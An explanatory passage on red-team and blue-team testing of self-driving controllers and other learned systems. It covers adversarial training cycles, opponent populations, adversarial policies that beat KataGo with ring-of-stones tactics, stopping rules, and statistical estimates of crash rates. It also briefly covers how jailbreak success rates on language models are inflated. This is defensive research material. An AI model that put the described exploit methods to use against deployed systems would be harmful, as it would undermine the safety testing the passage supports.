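While p is above ½, the blue team lowers the crash rate by reducing q. Once q falls below ½, the red team raises the crash rate by reducing p, and the blue team soon has reason to increase q again. Neither side can gain by moving away from p = q = ½, but when the teams alternate small steps, p and q circle that point instead of converging to it.

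The blue team can break the cycle by keeping both attacks in its test set and accepting a revision only if the worst crash rate across the set falls. Switching from early to late braking leaves the worst rate at 30%, so the blue team rejects it and learns that changing the timing alone won't help. The blue team might then try a controller that checks the gap behind before deciding when to brake. If that controller crashes in 8% of the cut-ins and 9% of the tailgater scenarios, the worst rate drops to 9% and the blue team accepts it. Under a stricter rule that no crash rate may rise, the blue team would reject the same controller because the cut-in rate rose from 5% to 8%.

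Old attacks can also stop being useful tests when the car's behavior changes. If the library stores a cut-in as a fixed path, timed for a car that reaches the junction after 5 seconds, a revised car that arrives half a second later may never meet the attacker, and so pass the test with the original flaw unfixed. Storing an attacker that reacts to the car avoids this, and so does searching nearby timings each time the blue team reruns an old attack.

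### The seesaw

A neural network can swing between failures even when there is no conflict between braking early and braking late, because training on one kind of scenario can overwrite what the network learned from another. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, calls this the *seesaw problem*. In Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Liu describes engineers who find a problem, simulate variations of it and train on them. Later, a different side of the same problem appears, or "completely new problems that have never appeared before".

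The 2026 *Nature Communications* study Liu was describing, *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, tries to reduce the seesaw by changing the training data. The other option Liu mentions, a new network architecture, takes too much time and money to repeat for every problem. The study builds on the same university's earlier testing method, which cut out the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and kept the moments that demand action (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

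The new study trains on near misses as well as crashes. Liu says near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. The additional examples help counter the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described, which gets worse with every round. Crashes show the policy only what to avoid, but near misses also contain manoeuvres that worked.

Near misses may also help with the seesaw because a revision is probably most likely to break the scenarios that the old policy only just survived, though Liu does not give this reason. A car that clears a cyclist by 30 centimetres has little room for any change in its steering. Including that pass in the training data may help the next revision preserve it.

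Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance at the Mcity track, and in one place "up to 90%". If this refers to the crash rate, the new policy crashed once for every ten crashes of the old one. But the university doesn't specify the measure, the baseline or the number of runs, so the figure is hard to compare with others. A large overall improvement could also hide new failures. If an old policy failed in 100 test scenarios and the new one fails in ten, all ten could be scenarios that the old policy passed, and only a scenario-by-scenario comparison would show this.

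### Keeping a population of opponents

A blue team that trains against one adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's attacks. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that new adversaries could easily exploit policies trained against a single one. When they instead started several adversaries from different random settings and drew one at random for each training run, the resulting policies were harder to exploit on several simulated robots. ISAACS, the method for training safety filters, uses a leaderboard of strong past opponents for much the same purpose.

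Drawing opponents at random ignores how useful each one still is for training. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed a more deliberate procedure, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO keeps a library of controllers and a library of red teams, runs every controller against every red team, and records the results in a table. It uses the table to compute a mixture for each side that the other side cannot exploit with anything already in its library. It then trains a new controller against the mixture of red teams and a new red team against the mixture of controllers, adds both to the libraries, and repeats.

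In the braking example, the table has two rows and two columns, and the red mixture is half cut-ins and half tailgaters. Against that mixture, braking early and braking late both crash 17.5% of the time. A controller that checks the gap behind would crash 8.5% of the time, so training against the mixture favors it. With only tailgaters in training, late braking would have looked better than checking the gap, with a crash rate of 5% instead of 9%.

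Such tables take more computation to fill in as they grow. Going from 19 controllers and 19 red teams to 20 of each adds 39 pairings, and each pairing may need thousands of simulations if failures are rare. A population of 20 red teams also offers little more protection than a single opponent if they all use versions of the same attack.

The surroundings matter too, because a tailgater may be harmless on a dry road but dangerous on a wet one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player settings that chooses the environment and opponent as a pair. A red team that chose them separately could test every kind of road and driver but still miss the combination that causes a crash.

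### Letting training sets compete

All of these methods choose scenarios by how badly the current policy does in them. But training on the scenario that causes the most crashes may not improve the policy most. *Lamarck's Driving School* judges a set of training scenarios by how well a policy drives after training on that set.

The search runs for 12 generations with 10 candidates in each. A candidate consists of a policy and a recipe for its training scenarios, which specifies features such as traffic density, speed and the usual gap between cars. Each policy trains for 25,000 steps on its own scenarios and is then evaluated on a separate set. The best candidates survive. In the next generation, four candidates keep an existing recipe, three combine two recipes and three use a randomly changed recipe. Every candidate inherits its parent's trained policy, a form of Lamarckian inheritance.

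The winning recipes did not get steadily harder or more dangerous. The researchers averaged them into a fixed sequence of six stages: dense traffic, smooth control, fast interactions with other cars, awkward road layouts, safe margins, and finally gentle traffic to consolidate what the policy had learned. They then trained new policies from scratch on this sequence and compared them with three alternatives, including closed-loop adversarial training (CAT). All the training scenarios were derived from the same 400 recordings in the Waymo dataset. The tests used 100 other Waymo scenes and 83 scenes from the nuScenes dataset.

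| Training | Overall score out of 100 | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes | Left the road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 78.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy to hard | 79.8 | 15.2% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| CAT | 80.1 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Fixed six-stage sequence | 82.7 | 13.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |
| Best policy from the evolutionary search | 84.0 | 16.0% | 13.3% | 7.2% |

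The first four rows are averages over five training runs. The last row is a single policy, the best of 120 trained in a search, and it was chosen using an evaluation set that included other nuScenes scenes, so the six-stage sequence is the fairer test. That sequence had the highest score, but on nuScenes its cars collided about as often as those trained by replay, and its advantage came from staying on the road. On Waymo, it had three fewer collisions per 100 scenes than CAT, but its own collision rate varied by about that much between training runs.

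In another experiment, the researchers replaced the search with randomly chosen scenarios at each stage and let the policy keep what it had learned. It scored 71.8, below the average for plain replay. This was one run, but it suggests that repeatedly changing the training data without a good reason can be worse than not changing it. However, searching for the right sequence took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as training one policy on the finished sequence, and nobody has shown that the same six stages would suit a different kind of policy or a robot arm.

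### Traffic without a red team

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) use no red team in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, the same policy drives all the cars, with randomly varied preferences so that some drive more aggressively than others. The policy isn't trained to cause crashes, but cars crossing the same junction get in each other's way, which creates many awkward situations over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic also drives better.

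The finished policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any human driving data. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Self-play also avoids many unsolvable scenarios, because no opponent gains from trapping the car.

Self-play is a serious alternative to the red-team game for common conflicts, such as merging and giving way. It is less convincing for failures that ordinary traffic seldom produces, even when the simulator runs a great deal of traffic. If all the simulated drivers share a weakness, none of them has learned to exploit it. A simple test would be to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it, with the usual requirement that the scenarios be solvable. Researchers have run that test on Go programs that were also trained by self-play.

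### Nine rounds of Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture, or remove from the board, any enemy group they completely surround. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that almost always beat KataGo, which was then the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late, although an amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

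KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting versions, along with a defence of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table shows how often each version lost to an attacker trained against it when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the compute used to train the version it attacked.

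| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, five months of defensive training | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, one year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version, nine rounds | 59% | 26% |

More than a year of patching had not fixed KataGo's vulnerability. By early 2024 the developers had added positions from two newer attacks to the training data, and another variant still beat KataGo. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't prove that KataGo got weaker, because the attackers differ from row to row.

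Tseng and colleagues' defence is the closest Go example of the full red-team and blue-team game. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until its results stopped improving, playing 18% of its practice games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The store of practice games was large enough to hold data from every earlier round, which prevented the cycling seen in the braking example. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers if allowed a modest amount of search.

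KataGo still lost to new attacks. The researchers trained a held-out adversary from an early version of the original attacker, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. Using yet another ring of stones, this adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above superhuman strength. Training the adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. To a human, the rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned each one separately rather than what they have in common. Keeping old attacks in training therefore stopped KataGo from forgetting them but did not teach it to generalise to new ones.

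The defence worked better with more search against the held-out adversary, whose win rate dropped to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. Further training did not raise it. The ninth-round attacker still won 42% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The defence also made KataGo weaker against its original version, which won 66% of their games at equal search. The researchers then trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, but an attacker beat it 78% of the time by building a ring.

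Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended problems to be harder than Go, which they consider unusually favourable because the legal moves are few and clear and the programs are already superhuman. That is plausible for the worst case, but no driver uses months of computing time to learn how to defeat one model of car. A failure that only such an opponent could produce may add almost nothing to the crash rate in use. A car also has less time than a Go program to examine its options. The Go results are strong evidence against expecting nine rounds to remove every failure, but they are only weak evidence about how much those rounds would reduce ordinary crashes.

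### When to stop

Most projects stop when the money or computing time runs out. This rule is easy to apply, but reaching the limit is no evidence that the system is safe. How the budget is divided still matters. In the Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. A blue team that splits its budget evenly between the two may find too few failures to use the compute it set aside for repairs.

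Stopping when the red team finds no new failures is risky if the search is weak, as the Go experiment shows. Tseng and colleagues' attackers did poorly after rounds five, six and eight, and anyone using this rule could have declared KataGo repaired. The ninth attacker beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds. The earlier attackers had done poorly because they got stuck in poor strategies during training, not because KataGo had become more robust.

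Two precautions make the rule more useful. One is to search for much longer than it took to find the last failure. If new failures turn up at random about once every 5,000 simulations, a search of 20,000 has only about a 2% chance of finding none. The other is to start at least one red team afresh, preferably with a different method. The "gift" attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly, came from an attacker trained from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before the original began to rely on rings.

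Testing the controller against existing opponents does not replace a fresh search. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play a card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an attacker trained specifically to beat it, though the researchers trained only one attacker per program.

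A red team may keep finding failures indefinitely, so some projects may prefer to stop when it finds no new *kinds* of failure. They can estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind with the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. Suppose a search has found 200 failures of 12 kinds, four of which have turned up only once. The estimate is 4/200, or 2%, so the blue team could expect about one new kind in the next 50 failures. If every kind had turned up several times, the estimate would be close to zero.

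The estimate applies only to the search that produced the failures, and a different red team may find kinds of failure that this one misses. It also depends on how broadly people define a kind. If all ring attacks count as one kind, all nine rounds of the Go experiment produced the same kind of failure, and this rule would have ended the work after the second round, with KataGo still losing. Work on a kind of failure is finished only when the controller also passes new examples from a search restricted to that kind.

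The number of simulations needed to find each new solvable failure is more informative than any of these yes-or-no rules. If the red team needed 500 simulations per failure in the first round, 5,000 in the third and 50,000 in the fifth, the revisions are making failures harder to find, and the trend gives a rough estimate of how many simulations another round would need. If the number stays near 500, the blue team is probably patching single scenarios and should change its method before running more rounds. The comparison is fair only if the red team searches equally well each time, so one search in every round should use the same method and budget and start from scratch.

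The blue team should also stop revising, and keep an earlier version, when each revision does more harm in ordinary scenarios than good in dangerous ones. The defended KataGo's losses to the original suggest that revisions can have this effect. The team can only go back if it has saved every version along with its results on the whole library.

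## Measuring whether the revised controller is safer

When the attack success rate falls after a revision, the controller has become better at surviving that red team's attacks, but it may still crash just as often on the road, or more often. In a hypothetical example, the red team searches for scenarios in which a cyclist falls in front of the car, and the blue team's revision cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 20%. But the revision also makes the car slightly worse at responding when the car ahead brakes hard, which this red team never tests.

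| Scenario | Real frequency | Crash rate before | Crash rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist falls in front of the car | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 20% |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Crashes per million scenarios, both kinds | | 1.8 | 2.2 |

With the revised controller, the attack success rate drops by three-quarters, but the car crashes 22% more often because hard braking is 10,000 times as common as falling cyclists.

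The failure rate can also fall because the red team is weak, or because the controller has learned to handle only that red team's attacks. Both happened with the Go program KataGo, which remained vulnerable to new attackers.

### Five tests for a revised controller

No single test covers all of these problems, so a blue team needs several:

| Test | What the team runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
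| Nominal scenarios | The same ordinary scenarios with the old and new controllers | New crashes, slower driving, needless stops |
| Past failures | The library of earlier attacks, with attackers that react to the car | Old faults that have returned |
| Fresh attack | A new search against the finished controller, including any guard | Failures that the revision created or moved |
| Held-out adversary | A red team that nobody used while revising the controller | Repairs that work only against familiar attacks |
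| Deployment estimate | Scenarios weighted by how often they really occur | The approximate accident rate in use |

The fresh attack has to adapt to the new controller. The gameplay filter for four-legged robots, for example, did well against random forces but almost always failed against an opponent trained to defeat it.

Once the blue team trains on an adversary's attacks, that adversary is no longer held out, so a project with many rounds needs several held-out adversaries or one saved for the end. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tests a fine-tuned driving policy on the scenes used for tuning and on separate ones, at the original attack strength and at double that strength. The separate scenes check for memorisation and the stronger attacks show how much margin the policy has, but the same generator produces all the attacks, so the results do not show how the policy handles a different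 adversary. Nie and colleagues ran that harder test by swapping generators between policies, and found larger drops in performance.

The team should also record how severe each crash is. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, a partly learned policy withstood attacks better than the other policies but remained brittle at high speed, so a crash count alone would have made it look safer than it was.

Teams can too easily choose a favourable test after seeing the results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers of language models publish their sampling method and pass marks before deciding on a release. The same rule would suit robot developers, who would also publish their search budget.

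### Comparing attack success rates

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from attacks on language models. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and was counted as successful if the best attempt worked, while the rival had one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 attempts.

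Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated a set of plain harmful requests, with no attack method, 50 times each, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods scored 88% on the same model. Success rates for robot red teams also depend on the number of attempts. RedVLA, for example, was allowed up to ten adjustments of the object in its headline results, and single runs of the finished scenes succeeded much less often. A fair comparison gives each red team the same number of runs, permitted scenarios and definition of failure, and includes a random search with the same number of runs.

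Errors in judging failures can distort the comparison too. If α is the true failure rate, the measured rate is

(share of real failures the judge catches) × α + (share of safe runs it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose two controllers both fail half the time. The judge catches 76% of the first controller's failures and flags 16% of its safe runs. For the second, it catches 90% and flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but its verdicts give failure rates of 46% and 60%. A simulator can detect a collision exactly, so this error matters mainly when people or models grade videos. To correct for it, evaluators can check a sample of verdicts separately for each controller.

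### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a controller fails in a share p of the scenarios it would meet in use. If a tester draws n scenarios independently from the deployment distribution, the chance that every run ends safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, since a controller that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* because the bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. US traffic has one death per about 98 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show by the same method that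 its death rate is lower.

The bound applies to one fixed controller. If the car crashes in run 2,000 and the blue team repairs it, the count restarts from zero. The bound also assumes the runs are independent. If 3,000 scenarios consist of ten variations on each of 300 recorded streets, and results from the same street have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The result is equivalent to about 1,580 independent runs, which raises the bound to roughly 0.19%.

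Showing that a new controller is safer than the old one takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of one controller. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to conclude that a controller's failure rate is below 1%, but a test needs about 3,700 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Running both controllers in the same scenarios reduces the second number if the two tend to fail in the same ones.

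If 3,000 runs of an adversarial search find no failures, that result does not bound the car's crash rate in use. The red team chose the scenarios, so they do not follow the deployment distribution, and each choice depended on earlier results. If the red team tried only cut-ins, the car could still hit every pedestrian. Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, however many attempts it contains. Ten clean searches that each started from scratch would show, with 95% confidence, that this red team succeeds in fewer than about 26% of its searches, but they would not bound the crash rate in use either.

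A clean search, meaning one that finds no failures, is still evidence of safety if the red team is known to be good at finding faults. Running the red team against the old controller is a convenient way to check this. Suppose it finds a failure in 90% of searches against controllers as faulty as the old one, and in 10% of searches against acceptable ones. A clean search is then nine times as likely with an acceptable controller (90% against 10%). If the red team instead finds a failure in 85% of searches against acceptable controllers, perhaps by causing unavoidable crashes, a clean search is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable one (15% against 10%). A higher attack success rate therefore doesn't make a red team more informative unless it helps distinguish faulty controllers from acceptable ones.

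Software testers have the same difficulty. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asked what assurance an automated search provides when it finds no bugs. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reveal something new. The simplest estimate is one divided by the number of inputs since the last discovery, but even a smoothed version varied by a factor of 10 to 1,000 during a test.

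### Weighting crashes by how often they happen

*Importance sampling* lets a team test mostly dangerous scenarios and still estimate the crash rate in ordinary use. Let p(x) be the real frequency of scenario x, q(x) the frequency with which the team simulates it, and F(x) equal 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The true crash rate is

μ = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · F(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, but the right-hand side is now an average over the scenarios that the team simulates. The team can therefore estimate μ from N runs as

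μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose that a cut-in really happens in one scenario in 10,000, but the team puts one in 20% of its runs. Each cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all of them in cut-ins, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one crash in 20,000 scenarios. The answer makes sense because about 200 runs had a cut-in and half of those crashed, and half of one in 10,000 is one in 20,000. (The cut-ins themselves must also be typical. If the team simulates mostly very close ones, it has to weight those separately.)

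According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), random sampling needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a failure rate of 10^(−r) to within 10%. For this crash rate, that means 2 million runs, whereas the weighted test gets about the same precision from 1,000.

However, that precision applies only to the cut-ins. The other 800 runs have a weight of about 1.25, so a single crash among them would have added 0.00125, or 25 times the whole estimate. By the rule of three, 800 clean runs show only that the car crashes in less than about 0.4% of ordinary scenarios. The test therefore falls far short of establishing 0.00005 as the car's total crash rate.

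Importance sampling is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every crash that can really happen, but in practice q(x) also has to be large enough for those crashes to appear in the team's runs. Suppose another kind of crash happens once in 50,000 scenarios, but the team simulates it once in 5 million, which gives it a weight of 100. Out of 5,000 sets of 1,000 runs, about 4,999 will miss it and underestimate the crash rate. The remaining set will include one such crash and put the rate at about 10%. The average over all 5,000 sets is right, but the blue team has only one set. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem in language models and notes that the estimate can collapse even while the test produces more failures.

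Drawing at least half the runs from the deployment distribution is a partial safeguard, because no weight can then exceed 2. This prevents the absurdly high estimates, but the runs can still miss a rare kind of crash.

Wrong frequencies are harder to detect because the test results don't reveal them. If cut-ins happen once in 2,000 scenarios instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Wrong frequencies can also reverse a comparison. In the opening example, the revision made the car more dangerous with the table's frequencies. But if cyclists fall in front of cars ten times as often as the table assumes, the old controller causes 9 crashes per million scenarios and the new one 4. A blue team should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible frequencies and check whether the same controller is still safer.

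### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known use of this idea in driving. It trains the surrounding traffic to test a car efficiently without distorting the estimated crash rate.

A drive involves many choices by many vehicles, and its weight is the product of p/q for every choice. If the red team alters hundreds of choices, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. Feng and colleagues therefore left nearly all the traffic driving as people do in recorded data. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. For all other choices, p/q is 1 and doesn't affect the product.

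They trained the network with larger penalties for crashes with larger weights, which pushed it to simulate the likelier crashes more often. Because most moments of a drive contain no danger, they deleted those moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In a separate experiment on finding crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

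The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary testing | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
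| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car drove among simulated vehicles that a computer added to its view of the road. The paper reports speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times, and the upper end of that range comes from these two tests.

The best evidence that the estimates are right comes from the simulated highway, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary drives. The car crashed in 0.32% of drives with the trained traffic and 0.000016% of ordinary drives, and the two rates agreed after weighting. This is a good check, although the ordinary drives included only about 37 crashes. The track results have no such check because nobody could drive 25 million tests on a track, and 156 tests could easily miss an entire kind of crash.

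In another version of the method, the network collected its own training data as it learned, instead of using a fixed way of collecting it. The crash rate during training rose, but the final estimate was too low. The version with fixed data collection also worked on a second driving program without retraining, at about 1,000 times the speed of ordinary testing. A blue team could therefore use it to test every revision in the same traffic. But the tests vary only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, so they don't measure the risk of crashes caused by fog or a dirty camera.

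### Other ways to estimate the failure rate

Researchers have more recently searched for failures in commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based method found failures in a self-driving truck system where random testing found none. Estimating a reliable failure rate from such failures is a further step, and researchers have tried several approaches.

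*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the current state. When a controller has to keep a pendulum upright, the network learns to push the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. The method, called SPAIS, treats near failures as partial failures early on, because complete failures are usually too rare to learn from alone.

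They compared it with three alternatives on four simulated systems whose true failure rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 runs, and the table gives its average error as a percentage of the true rate:

| Method | Pendulum | Car and pedestrian | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
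| Earlier reinforcement-learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| SPAIS | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy search learned to push it only one way, so it missed about half the failures. Its ten repeated runs gave similar estimates, with a standard deviation of just 5 percentage points, but those estimates were about half the true value. Repeating an estimate with the same method therefore does not protect against missing a kind of failure.

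Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a surrogate model to the results so far, as in other Bayesian optimisation. They choose new runs where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain, along its predicted border between success and failure, and among the predicted failures most likely to occur. They then estimate the failure probability by applying the surrogate to a fine grid of scenarios and weighting each predicted failure by how often its scenario occurs in reality.

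Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. The scenarios varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 runs in the search, but its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%, so random sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. They say the method is helping to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

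The paper acknowledges that the 0.58% depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. It assumes approach angles centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and suggests fitting these values to flight records instead. The surrogate can also count a failing region as safe if no run has landed there. On a test problem with two separate failing regions, a search that only refined the border had an average error of 94%, while a search that used all three ways of choosing runs had an average error of 4%. Covering every combination also becomes impractical as scenarios involve more quantities. A grid with 500 values for each of two quantities has 250,000 points, but one with six quantities would have more than 10¹⁶.

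*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes using a surrogate to help choose where to sample, then weighting the results from the real simulator. With this method, a mistake in the surrogate tends to make the estimate noisier instead of directly labelling a failing scenario as safe.

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem of a search that ends without finding a failure. The method divides the range of possible scenarios into boxes and fits a separate surrogate model in each. If the surrogate predicts with high confidence that all scenarios in a box pass, or that all fail, the method labels the box accordingly. Otherwise it splits the box and runs more tests, until the boxes reach a minimum size or the test budget runs out. This produces a map of safe, failing and undecided regions, with a bound on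 the probable error in the labels.

The way undecided regions are counted can change the estimate a lot. On one mathematical test function, the failing region covered about 8% of the space, and the surrogates estimated its size almost exactly. Counting every undecided box as failing, which is the cautious choice, gave 29%. Part-X measures a share of the search space, not of real driving. A box that covers 1% of all combinations of speed and distance may contain one real journey in a million, or one in ten. To get an accident rate, the team still has to weight each box by how often its conditions occur in real driving. Part-X can also analyse runs that another red team has already made, so it could show which of two red teams left more of the space undecided.

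*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a weighted estimate with a firmer statistical guarantee, an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs. The bound accounts for chance in the sampling, but it can't correct a wrong model of how often scenarios occur.

### Coverage

Because every estimator can miss a kind of failure, a team also needs to know which kinds of scenario it has tried. *Coverage* measures this, usually by dividing scenarios into bins and counting how many contain at least one test. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of both approach angle (8 bins) and initial distance (9 bins).

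Those two figures leave out the combinations. Nine well-chosen tests could fill every bin in both lists and still cover only 9 of the 72 pairs of angle and distance. The paper ran more than 1,000 scenarios, so its own coverage of pairs may be much better, and it adds a weighted index to take account of combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026) includes pairs directly:

Cov = α · Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

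Cov_d is the share of bins filled for feature d, w_d is that feature's importance, and Cov_pair is the share of pairs filled. With α = 0.5, the nine tests would score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 12.5%, or about 56%. One of the features in WM-Cov is whether a scenario is valid evidence, which helps stop a red team from filling bins with impossible scenes.

Sorting tests into bins by angle and distance can miss the order of events. *STADA* (2026) instead measures coverage against formal rules about what must happen over time. For example, if a car must wait until a pedestrian has left the crossing, a useful set of tests would include a pedestrian who turns back halfway.

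*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that finer bins need more tests, while coarser ones cover the possibilities less thoroughly. It also estimates how often each kind of scenario occurs per hour of driving. Multiplying that frequency by the crash rate in each bin and summing the results gives crashes per hour, so the same bins can be used for both coverage and the deployment estimate.

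A high coverage score doesn't show that the car passed its tests, and it is useful only if the team chose the right features to cover. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that choosing a meaningful measure is still an open problem. A held-out adversary can also help find missing features. If it finds a crash that depends on something no bin describes, such as a low sun behind a traffic light, the team should add that feature and recalculate the coverage of its earlier tests.

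## Checking results on real machines and using them as safety evidence

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can be wrong about a real machine, which it calls *false alarms* and *false confidence*. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen on the real machine, perhaps because the simulated tyres grip less than real ones. The blue team wastes time on it and may retrain a policy that had nothing wrong with it. False confidence is more dangerous, because the real machine would fail in a scenario that it passes in the simulator, perhaps because the simulator doesn't model camera glare. A red team that uses only that simulator can't find the failure.

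Red-teaming probably produces more false alarms than random testing. If a flaw in the simulated lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) makes it miss cyclists at one angle, random tests will seldom hit that angle, but a search that rewards collisions will keep returning to it.

Researchers rarely check whether a simulator and a real vehicle produce the same safety outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving. About 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Comparisons of images, detected objects or paths were far more common. These comparisons help improve a simulator, but a car can still brake later in simulation than it would on the road, even when the simulated images closely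 resemble real ones.

### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made an early comparison between safety verdicts from simulation and those from a full-size car. The car ran the open-source driving software Apollo and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian, who stopped partway and then walked on, was crossing. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

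About 2% of 1,294 simulated scenarios were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven scenarios to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road:

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
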